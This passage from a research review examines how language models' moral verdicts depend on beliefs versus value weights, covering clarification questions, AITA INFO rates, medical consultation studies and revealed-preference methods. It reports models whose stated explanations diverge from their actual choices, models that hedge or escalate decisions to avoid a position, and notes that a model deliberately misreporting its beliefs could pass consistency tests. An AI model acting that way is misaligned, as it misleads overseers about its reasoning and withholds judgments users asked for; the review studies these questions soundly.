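A model's explanation may also be a poor guide to what produced its verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took 250 posts from the same forum and put short, irrelevant emotional stories before them, such as one about a foul smell. The stories shifted the probabilities of particular verdicts by as much as 28 percentage points on average, but the values in the models' explanations did not change significantly. The study covered GPT-4.1 and three small open models, and it sorted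 values into only five broad categories, so it may have missed finer changes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also found that some of the 13 models it tested gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose.

Putting values in the prompt can still change a model's verdicts. Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values drawn from people's explanations of similar dilemmas and told them to judge by those values. The gap between the share of people who found the conduct acceptable and the share of model answers that did fell from an average of 22 percentage points to 8. But each set also included a score for how important each value was, so the prompts changed both what the models considered and how much weight they gave it. We therefore can't tell from the improvement which of these caused the original gap.

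## Asking for the missing facts

A judge who realises that a description leaves out something important can guess or ask. A *clarification question* is a request for a missing fact, made before or instead of giving a verdict. Someone judging Dana might first ask whether anything had alarmed her. Such a question can reveal more about the judge than a verdict does, because it shows which gap the judge noticed and thought worth filling.

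### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, a question is worth asking if the *value of information* outweighs the time, effort or annoyance of asking. This value is the amount by which the answer can be expected to reduce the loss from a wrong decision.

In the Dana case, the model puts the chance of danger at 0.4 and approves. The chance that the intrusion was needless is 0.6, and a needless intrusion carries a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Suppose the model can first ask whether Dana had seen a warning sign. Assume that parents always see one if their son is in danger, and that one in six parents of a safe son also sees one. The chance of a yes is then 0.5. A yes would raise the chance of danger to 0.8, and the model would approve with an expected loss of 0.2. A no would lower the chance of danger to 0, and the model would object with no expected loss. The average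 expected loss after asking is 0.1, so asking lowers it by 0.5.

The table repeats the calculation for Ruth, Karl and Nora. Nora shares the model's p and m but sets the cost of a needless intrusion at 20.

| Judge | p after a yes | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ruth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
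| Karl | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Nora | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Ruth, Karl and the model all approve after a yes and object after a no. Nora approves only if p is above 20/24, or about 0.83, so she objects after either answer and has no reason to ask.

### What silence and questions show

A judge might give a verdict on Dana without asking anything for several reasons. The judge may be sure whether the son was in danger, or may be unsure but think asking isn't worthwhile, as in the model when the penalty for a question is above 0.5. Like Nora, the judge may hold values on which the answer wouldn't matter. Or the judge may never have noticed that a fact was missing.

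A researcher can separate some of these explanations by supplying the missing fact. If a judge objects whether or not Dana saw a warning sign, Nora's kind of explanation fits. If the verdict depends on the sign, the judge had some other reason for not asking. The researcher can then remove any drawback to asking and see whether the judge asks questions.

A person's question also tells us something about their value weights. Anyone who asks about the warning sign in order to decide must have a threshold between 0 and 0.8, so they must consider a needless intrusion less than four times as bad as a missed danger. This rules out Nora's weights but not Ruth's or Karl's.

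Whether a judge asks a question can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in its verdicts. If a judge doubles both m and i, the threshold stays at 0.2 and every verdict stays the same, but the value of asking rises from 0.5 to 1.0. If the penalty for asking is 0.7, the judge with the doubled figures will ask and the original model won't. But a judge who simply minds asking less would behave the same way.

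All this assumes that the judge cares about getting the case right. In a survey, a wrong verdict on Dana has no consequences for the respondent. An adviser whom Dana consults beforehand has much more reason to ask for the missing facts.

### ClarifyDelphi

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to find the question whose answer would most affect a moral judgment. The system relied on Delphi, an earlier model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgments, which estimates how likely an act is to be bad, ok or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but offering it to a toddler is not, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

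Training went as follows:

1. A question generator proposed a question about a short description. It had first learned from crowd workers, who wrote five questions for each of 6,425 situations while imagining that a colleague had come to them for advice.
2. An answer generator invented two answers, one that strengthened the usual judgment and one that weakened it. For "It's bad to be a snitch" and a question about why snitching might be beneficial, a weakening answer was that it would save someone's life.
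3. A filter removed answers that contradicted the description or added nothing to it. Another model merged each remaining answer with the description into one sentence.
4. Delphi judged the two sentences, and the question earned a higher reward the more the two judgments diverged.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the question generator to earn higher rewards.

The researchers measured the divergence with a standard formula, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are Delphi's probabilities after the two answers, and M is the average of P and Q, then

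divergence = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the three judgments. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the answers make no difference and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. If one answer led Delphi to say 90 percent bad and 10 percent ok, and the other led it to say 90 percent good and 10 percent ok, the divergence would be 0.9.

This reward resembles the value of information but leaves out parts of it. It ignores how likely each answer is, so a question with one dramatic, far-fetched answer can score as well as a question about a real doubt. It can also reward a shift from mild to severe condemnation, which leaves the verdict unchanged. It doesn't account for the time and effort of asking. The finished system asks the user a question after every description, so it can't show when a question is unnecessary.

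Crowd workers evaluated questions about 500 new situations. They set aside irrelevant or uninformative questions, then judged each situation and tried to think of one answer that would support their judgment and one that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44 percent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37 percent for a system that always asked a "why" question and 34 percent for the question generator without reinforcement learning. The "why" questions did well, which fits the evidence that intentions are among the most important facts that vignettes omit.

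People and Delphi didn't always agree about which questions mattered. One rival system wrote many questions and picked the one with the greatest divergence. Its invented answers reversed Delphi's judgment 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ClarifyDelphi, yet people could think of answers in both directions for only 35 percent of its questions. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated. Delphi may also have given some facts a different weight than people did.

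The crowd workers also differed among themselves. Given "tipping people decently", three of the five asked in some way about the quality of the service, and another asked whether the person could afford to tip. They may have given different weight to the service and the tipper's finances, or the fourth worker may just have assumed that the service was good.

### The INFO verdict

The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole gives its members an explicit way to ask for missing facts. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) describes the forum's rules. A commenter can tag a comment with one of five judgments. Four indicate who was at fault, and the fifth, INFO, means "more information needed". Members vote on the comments, and after 18 hours the top-scoring comment's tag becomes the forum's verdict.

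People rarely use INFO. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, found it in 2.1 percent of about 52,000 individual judgments on 2,500 posts. The true share was probably a little higher, because their software detected only 78 percent of INFO tags but at least 86 percent of every other kind.

Narrators sometimes edit their posts in response to comments. Lourie and colleagues recovered the original texts so that later additions wouldn't reveal the verdict. This is sensible in a test of prediction, but commenters who arrived late may have judged the edited version. A model given the original then has fewer facts than some of the people it is compared with, and part of any disagreement will come from that.

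Models choose INFO even less often. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took the 1,000 posts from early 2025 that had most divided commenters and removed any edits and updates. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each judged every post three times, with INFO among the options. All three models chose it for 0.2 percent of the posts in every run, about a tenth of the human rate in *Scruples*. The two studies used different posts, and the newer set excluded those under 1,000 characters, which may have left less to ask about. Gemini's rate rose to between 1.2 and 1.6 percent in the opening round when the instructions said that a debate with another model would follow.

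These low rates don't show that the models judged they had enough information, because a model that chooses INFO in a test gives up its verdict without getting a reply. A commenter who chooses INFO on the forum may get one.

Many test formats don't allow even this much. In one prompt, Shaw and colleagues limited the answer to A or B and banned replies beginning "I cannot". In another, they allowed only "It's good," "It's wrong," or "It's acceptable." Researchers also remove requests for information from the human data. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) discarded INFO comments and kept 1.26 million comments with the other four verdicts. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), an earlier study of seven older models, recorded some refusals as INFO. Refusals made up less than 0.1 percent of replies, but they could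 still affect the INFO count noticeably because models hardly ever choose that verdict.

Dropping the fixed options doesn't solve the problem. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the posts with no instructions, their classifier labeled 21 percent of the replies as having no verdict, compared with 0.2 and 2 percent under two structured prompts. Most of those replies gave advice without a judgment rather than asking questions. The classifier also overused the no-verdict label, assigning it to 40 percent of a validation sample, compared with 15 to 19 percent for human raters.

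### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognise ambiguity with how often they ask about it. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The answer to "Who was the president?", for example, depends on the year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made requests for clarification even rarer.

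The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. Part of their success came from using that label too readily. Still, the result fits *Discerning What Matters*, in which models did well at naming missing information when told to. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful and models learn not to express uncertainty. All ten models are now old, and none of the questions were moral.

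Medical studies cover newer models and real conversations about personal problems. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) points out that patients often leave details out of a first message because they don't know which ones matter. One user asked how to reduce a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and needed no action.

In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the most common gap for most models was the patient's past medical history. The omission rate was 0.93 for GPT-5.5, 0.87 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for DeepSeek-V3. Models also often failed to follow up when a patient's answer was unclear. For *MedRoundsQA* (2026), reviewers examined 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a wrong diagnosis. In 30 percent of these, the model never asked the few questions the reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient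 with possible heart failure became breathless when lying down. Because the sample contained only wrong diagnoses, it doesn't show how often the models skipped such questions overall.

Missing context may make a model much less helpful. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a randomised study with 1,298 members of the public. Models working alone from the written scenarios identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes the large gap in such studies to users struggling to provide the necessary context. Better questions from the model might have narrowed the gap, though they wouldn't help a user who misunderstands or ignores the advice.

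It isn't clear how far these results apply to moral conversations. Doctors have standard lists of what to ask, and a diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong. Nobody has a similar list of questions for a mother who has read her son's messages, and deciding what to ask her depends partly on values.

### Whether new facts change the verdict

Asking for missing facts helps only if the model uses the answer. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested how GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to new facts in 200 dilemmas. A simulated user volunteered the facts, so the models didn't have to ask for them. For instance, if a model advised the user to expose unethical practices at a resort, the user might reply that there was no WiFi and they were leaving in two hours. Another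 model rated the advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

In everyday dilemmas, the new facts moved the average rating by as much as 0.66 in the expected direction, while remarks about the weather had no effect. Claude's ratings moved least, by up to 0.4. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, they moved by only 0.15 when the new fact favoured the action, but Claude still responded to facts against acting. Claude may have given the favourable facts little weight or doubted them, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two.

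These shifts are probably larger than an ordinary answer would produce, because a model wrote each new fact specifically to oppose the earlier advice. Tennant and colleagues also acknowledge that the additions often combined factual and moral information. Some of the shifts may therefore be responses to an argument rather than changes of construal.

Asking for missing facts spreads them over several turns, which can also change the verdict. In the same study, presenting one consideration for an action and one against it in separate turns, instead of together, changed the verdict in 10 to 24 percent of cases, with models favouring whichever came last. A researcher who compares verdicts before and after an answer therefore needs a control condition in which the original description already contains the same fact.

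The kind of question the model asks also matters. In one variation, the researchers fixed the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?", and the simulated user then stated a view. GPT and both Gemini models shifted towards that view by 2 to 6.5 percent on average, while Claude showed no significant shift. Dana's opinion that she did nothing wrong is much weaker evidence about the case than her account of what she saw, but a model that asks for her opinion may end up agreeing with it.

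### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should consider several interpretations of an ambiguous request and, where it can, give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. In live conversation, it should limit the combined burden that wrong assumptions, unnecessary questions and overlong replies place on the user, which is close to the value-of-information rule. OpenAI generally discourages clarification questions when a program will process the output, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear.

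Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should attend to goals and standards that the user hasn't stated. On long tasks that Claude carries out alone, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic also suggests that it imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best overall. This resembles the calculation for Dana before anyone asks her anything, where the judge averages over the possible facts and accepts that the verdict will sometimes be wrong.

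Both companies wrote this guidance for requests in general. A model that applies it to a moral verdict has to work out for itself which missing facts would matter, and that depends on how much weight it gives each value.

### Evasion and burden

A model can use questions to avoid taking a position. It can always find one more thing to ask about Dana, and a user who wanted a judgment may never get it. *MedRoundsQA* provides some evidence of this kind of avoidance. The most common failure, at 40 percent, was that the model hedged or suggested generic further tests after it had already gathered enough evidence. The same models also sometimes asked too little.

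*Act or Escalate?* (2026) suggests that models can decline a moral decision for reasons unrelated to missing facts. Six models, including Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, could escalate a decision instead of making it. They escalated between 68 and 100 percent of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The paper interprets this as appropriate uncertainty about cases with no objectively correct answer. But the average rate fell only from about 92 percent to 90 percent when the models received an extra piece of information. If they were escalating because they lacked facts, the rate should have fallen more, unless the facts supplied were irrelevant. Leaving such decisions to people may be right, but researchers shouldn't count it as asking for clarification.

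A researcher can distinguish a real question from an evasion by asking the judge to say beforehand what verdict each answer would lead to. A judge with a real question about Dana can say that reading the messages was acceptable if she had seen a warning sign and wrong if she hadn't. The researcher can then supply an answer and check whether the judge gives the matching verdict.

A model can also give the user this kind of conditional verdict instead of asking a question, which saves a round of conversation. This works well when one fact is missing, but three independent yes-or-no facts produce eight combinations, and eight verdicts are tedious to read.

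Even sincere questions are a burden. In *AIPatient Arena*, the rate of repetitive questioning was 0.52 for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, and 0.38 for Qwen3. A model should stop asking when the value of the information is less than the burden of another question. Once Dana says she saw a warning sign, the model's expected loss is only 0.2, and another question can reduce it by at most that much. If asking a question adds 0.25 to the loss, the model should ask the first one and then give its verdict.

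Asking for missing facts can burden other people as well as the user. To find out how serious the danger was, a model might ask Dana what the messages said. Her answer could improve its judgment, but it would also reveal more about her son's private life, and he has no say in whether she replies.

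## Why verdicts alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Many different pairs of beliefs and value weights lead to the same verdicts, so we can't tell from verdicts alone which pair a judge has. Economists and statisticians call this an *identification problem*, meaning that different explanations fit the same data equally well. Most tests collect only verdicts, but the clarification questions a judge asks also reveal something about what they believe and care about.

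### One verdict, many explanations

In the Dana case, a judge approves whenever p is greater than i / (i + m). Someone who approves may think the son was probably in danger, or may think danger was unlikely but dread missing it. Any p above 0 can lead to approval if m is large enough relative to i.

Agreement can therefore hide differences. Tomas puts the chance of danger at only 0.1, but he considers a missed danger 12 times as bad as a needless intrusion. His score is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so he approves, as the model does, although his belief and his weights both differ from the model's. If Tomas and the model both learn that the chance of danger is really 0.15, they will disagree. The model's score becomes 0.6 − 0.85 = −0.25, so it objects, while Tomas's score rises to 1.8 − 0.85 = 0.95, so he approves more strongly.

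Collecting verdicts on many cases doesn't solve the problem. Dividing both sides of the original inequality by (1 − p) × i gives another form of the approval rule:

p / (1 − p) × m / i > 1

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of danger. If a judge always puts these odds at half the model's figure but gives a missed danger twice the model's weight, the two differences cancel. The judge then gives the same verdict as the model on Dana and every other parent, however many cases the researcher adds. Asking how strongly the judge approves may not help either. The model's score of 1.0 comes from 1.6 − 0.6, and a judge with p = 0.1, m = 16 and i = 2/3 gets the same two numbers.

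Predicting a judge's choices accurately does not separate its beliefs from its values either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of held-out choices. The models evidently chose consistently, but a model may rank one policy above another because it predicts that the policy will work better or because it gives more weight to the policy's goal.

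### Spurious unanimity

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin studied agreement that rests on conflicting grounds. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, credits him with the phrase *spurious unanimity* and gives the example of two confident sides that agree to go to war.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions of craft and farming and its fast-growing, Westernised neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring a flood of people, products and techniques, and they welcome it because they want the old way of life to disappear. The others expect only a little extra traffic, and they welcome the bridge as a convenience that will leave the old way of life intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but the second group would presumably turn against it if they came to share the first group's forecast.

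The algebra is short. Suppose that plan a leads to outcome c if some event E happens and to outcome c′ if it doesn't, while plan b does the reverse. A person who maximises expected value prefers a to b when

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)] > 0

where P is the probability the person gives to an event and U is the *utility*, or value, the person gives to an outcome. For someone who thinks E likely and prefers c, both brackets are positive. For someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers c′, both are negative, and the product is positive again. Mongin shows that under the standard theory of rational choice, two people will agree in this way about infinitely many pairs of plans if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

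The Dana case could produce the same kind of agreement. A model might approve because it expects the son never to find out and thinks that finding out would hurt him. A person might approve because she expects him to find out and thinks it would teach him to be careful online. Tomas and the model also agree, but the differences behind their agreement are smaller. Both think danger is less likely than safety and that missing a danger is worse than intruding needlessly, so they differ only in degree.

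Mongin was criticising the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He argued that spurious unanimity, where people share a preference for conflicting reasons, gives an outside observer no reason to accept or reject that preference. A similar caution applies to tests that count matching verdicts. The high agreement that Machidon and colleagues found between models and people could include many verdicts that match for conflicting reasons, and a new fact might make those verdicts diverge.

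Mongin can tell which agreements are spurious because he assumes the observer knows everyone's probabilities and utilities. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that an outcome's value depends on the circumstances in which it occurs, which would make those probabilities and utilities hard to infer from choices.

### State-dependent utility

That complication is known as *state-dependent utility*. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to infer people's beliefs from their choices between bets. In 1954 Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with an apparently unique probability for every event. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that the probability is unique only if a given prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. People's choices can't show whether this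 assumption is true.

In a numerical example adapted from Baccelli, a woman doesn't mind whether a ticket pays her £10 if it rains tomorrow or £10 if it stays dry. She may think the chance of rain is one-half, which is the usual conclusion, or she may put it at one-third and value money twice as much on a wet day, perhaps because she would need a taxi. Her choices would be the same in both cases, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1.

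The trick works for any probabilities above zero. If a researcher replaces a probability p with another probability q, and multiplies the value of every outcome in that state by p/q, each product stays the same:

q × (p/q) × u = p × u

The Dana formula has this structure because m counts only if the son is in danger and i counts only if he isn't. A researcher can therefore assume a smaller chance of danger and a larger m and still predict the same verdicts.

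Many decision theorists have concluded that choices can reveal a person's beliefs about an event only when that person can influence it. Baccelli argues that this condition is too strict and that some alternatives to expected utility theory are less exposed to the problem. He still thinks the problem is just as embarrassing for anyone trying to infer beliefs from choices.

The economist Drèze describes how probabilities and values can sometimes be separated. A sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or one that breaks his mast. His bets on these outcomes reveal only the products of his probabilities and his values. But he could also take on a volunteer crew, which would make a broken mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. Both options change the probabilities but not the value of each outcome,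 so his choices about them provide the information needed to separate the two. Drèze points out that the separation matters in medicine, where people often say that a decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's values.

A researcher can imitate the forecast by writing different chances of danger into versions of the Dana vignette and finding the chance at which a judge starts to approve. This works only if readers believe the stated chance, and Shou and colleagues found that they often don't. A more direct remedy is to ask judges how likely they think the danger is, which gives an *elicited belief*. A judge's *revealed preferences* are the value weights that best explain their choices, given that belief. Strict followers of Savage's programme don't accept verbal reports as evidence, but researchers who study language models have adopted this remedy.

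### Recovering weights from reported beliefs

In May 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the method to medical diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, all since superseded. The cases came from four areas: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The procedure was as follows:

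1. Give the model a patient's details and ask for the probability that the patient has the condition. This is the elicited belief, p.
2. Separately, give it the same details and ask for a decision. It can diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.
3. Write down the expected loss of each decision. A diagnosis costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Ruling the condition out costs p × the cost of a missed illness. Deferring has a fixed cost.
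4. Assume that the model usually, but not always, picks the decision with the lowest expected loss.
5. Find the costs that make the model's actual decisions across all the patients as probable as possible.

For step 4 the researchers used the *logit* model, a standard tool for analysing choices:

chance of choosing a decision = e^(−its expected loss) / sum of e^(−expected loss) over all three decisions

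Suppose p is 0.2 and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 6 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected losses are then 0.8 for diagnosing the condition, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The formula gives these decisions probabilities of 33, 22 and 45 percent.

The method can recover only the ratios between costs, because a model that assigns large costs to errors and chooses very erratically behaves like one that assigns small costs and chooses less erratically. For moral questions, the ratio is usually what matters. A doctor forced to choose between the two diagnoses would switch when p passed the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, which is the same formula as Dana's threshold with different labels.

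Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use, first for the area of medicine in general and then for particular patients. The table shows how often the models' decisions were best given the probabilities and costs in question. For the last two columns, the researchers included a probability in the decision prompt and recovered the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model states in general | Costs it states for a patient | Recovered costs | Recovered, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Recovered, with the true probability in the prompt |
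|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The models' statements were a poor guide to their decisions, often describing a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than the decisions implied. Asking a model how bad it would be to miss a danger to Dana's son might produce a similarly exaggerated answer.

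The comparison favours the recovered costs because the researchers chose them to fit these same decisions. Even so, Llama's recovered costs did barely better than the costs it stated for particular patients. In some settings, the models also deferred on almost every patient. A very low deferral cost will match nearly all such decisions, but those decisions then provide little evidence of how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

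Errors in the reported probabilities could distort the recovered costs. Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the reports by about 10 percent on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5 percent. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2 percent. Neither check would reveal a consistent bias, however. For example, if a model always reported half the odds it acted on, the method would double the weight the model appears to give to missed illness.

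### What happens when the prompt supplies a probability

If beliefs and weights are separate parts of a decision, changing one should leave the other alone. Yamin and colleagues tested this by giving the models new costs in some prompts and true probabilities in others. They calculated how much each change should reduce the total cost of the model's errors, then compared that prediction with the actual reduction.

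When the prompt specified costs, predictions based on the assumption that the model would adopt those costs and keep its beliefs correlated at 0.56 with the real reductions. The models didn't always adopt the costs they were given. Their implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some overshot the target, and others moved away from it in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. Predictions that used the costs recovered after the prompt correlated at 0.91.

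When the prompt supplied the true probability, predictions that changed only the models' beliefs had a correlation of −0.26 with the real reductions, so larger predicted reductions tended to go with slightly smaller real ones. Predictions that changed both the beliefs and the recovered costs had a correlation of 0.75. Supplying a fact had also changed the models' apparent values. They deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of a wrong diagnosis.

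The correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 are less impressive than they look, because the researchers inferred the costs used in those predictions from the same decisions whose effects they were predicting. The −0.26 result is more informative because it came from a real forecast.

The models' implied costs also changed when the prompt repeated the probability they had reported themselves, which added no new evidence about the patient. Perhaps seeing the number led the models to compare it with a cut-off, which they hadn't done when given only a description of symptoms. Or perhaps the reported probability had little to do with their original decisions, and they began to use it only when it appeared in the prompt. The consistency of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from about 75 percent to 100 percent, which fits both explanations.

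This complicates any test that corrects a judge's facts and treats the remaining disagreement as a matter of values. If a researcher tells the model that the chance of danger to Dana's son was 0.1 and the model changes its verdict, it may have applied the new figure and weighed the considerations as before, or the figure may have led it to weigh them differently.

### Whether reported beliefs guide decisions

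All this depends on whether the probability a model reports is the one it acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes two tests of this that require no assumptions about how the model weighs its errors.

The *sufficiency* test checks whether a model's reported belief includes all the model's information about the outcome. A model might give many patients the same 30 percent chance of heart disease, but diagnose it in some and rule it out in others. If the diagnosed patients have the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions contain information that its reports left out. If its decisions depended only on its reported belief, apart from random variation, there would be no such difference.

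The *monotonicity* test checks whether the model increasingly chooses actions that are better if the patient is ill as its reported probability of illness rises. It isn't obvious where deferring ranks among the three possible actions, so the researchers sorted the reported probabilities into five groups from low to high and looked for a set of values under which the choices moved steadily in the right direction.

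The researchers ran the tests on the same four model configurations and four areas of medicine, 16 combinations in all. Every combination failed the sufficiency test. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition first from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 15 percent for Llama, but only 5 or 6 percent for the other three. The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker form of the condition, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated it.

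So the stronger models' reports were imperfect but useful descriptions of the beliefs behind their decisions. Researchers who use these reports to recover value weights should expect some error, because any beliefs the reports omit will affect either the recovered weights or the part of the model's behaviour that the formula treats as random.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the reported belief. They don't claim that passing proves the model holds that belief. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

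A model can pass the decision tests without having coherent probabilities. The researchers asked models for the overall chance of illness, then for the chance given each possible value of another fact, such as a test result. The overall figure should equal the average of the others, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually departed from this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

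### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as something a researcher infers from many answers rather than one. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify who has a hidden hostile role. Each model answered 16 questions about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

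The researchers then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers. They inferred the number from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, one reported probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers, which supports asking the model for its probability only once.

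Many of the decisions came in three forms. A prompt might tell the model to act if the probability was above one-third, say that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gained 2 points if won and lost 1 if not. All three imply the same threshold for a judge who maximises expected value. When the decision was a bet, however, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they acted. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the paper shows in detail. So when a weaker model gives different verdicts on two wordings of a moral case, its belief may be the same in both.

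One of Smolin and Wilder's results raises a doubt about asking for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's reports on the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model that reports 0.4 in one conversation may have reached 0.6 through its reasoning in the conversation where it decides. Averaging reports gives a better estimate of the model's typical belief but can't recover the belief behind a particular decision.

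In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can correctly report what drives their choices. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug, for example, had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From 400 problems, the researchers estimated how strongly each attribute influenced a model's choices. These estimates predicted 80.4 percent of its choices on 100 new problems, but the model named the attribute with the most estimated influence only 61.0 percent of the time.

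Some of the mismatches were near ties between two attributes. Freedman and Toni also tested all 314 mismatches from three of their settings, including the near ties, by removing one attribute from the description. Removing the attribute their estimates had picked out changed the choice in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named. The estimates evidently captured real influences on the models' choices that the models' explanations often missed.

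It isn't clear that they captured values. The prompt told the models to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. A model that gives safety a lot of weight may do so because it believes safer drugs lead to better outcomes, not because it cares about safety for its own sake. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure the models' beliefs about how each attribute affects outcomes.

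### From diagnosis to moral judgment

These methods are easier to develop in medicine because researchers can find out whether the patient was ill. In a moral case, the disputed fact may be whether Dana was worried or merely nosy. Nobody may ever find that out, and if the vignette is invented, there may be no answer.

Most of the method works without a true answer to whether Dana was worried. A researcher can ask a model how likely it is that she was, collect its verdict separately, and repeat this for many versions of the story. The verdicts should become more favourable as the reported probability rises, and the probability at which the model starts to approve gives an estimate of its weights. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis doesn't need a true answer either, since it compares a model's answers only with one another. Their Werewolf results are also encouraging, because a player's hidden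 role is a little like a hidden motive.

Only the sufficiency test requires knowing the truth. Researchers could run it on real disputes in which the facts later came out, then assume that the model's reports are equally good elsewhere. The medical results suggest caution about this assumption, since a model's reports can be more complete on one subject than on another. The decision reduced prediction error by an average of 16 percent for heart disease but only 2 percent for fever.

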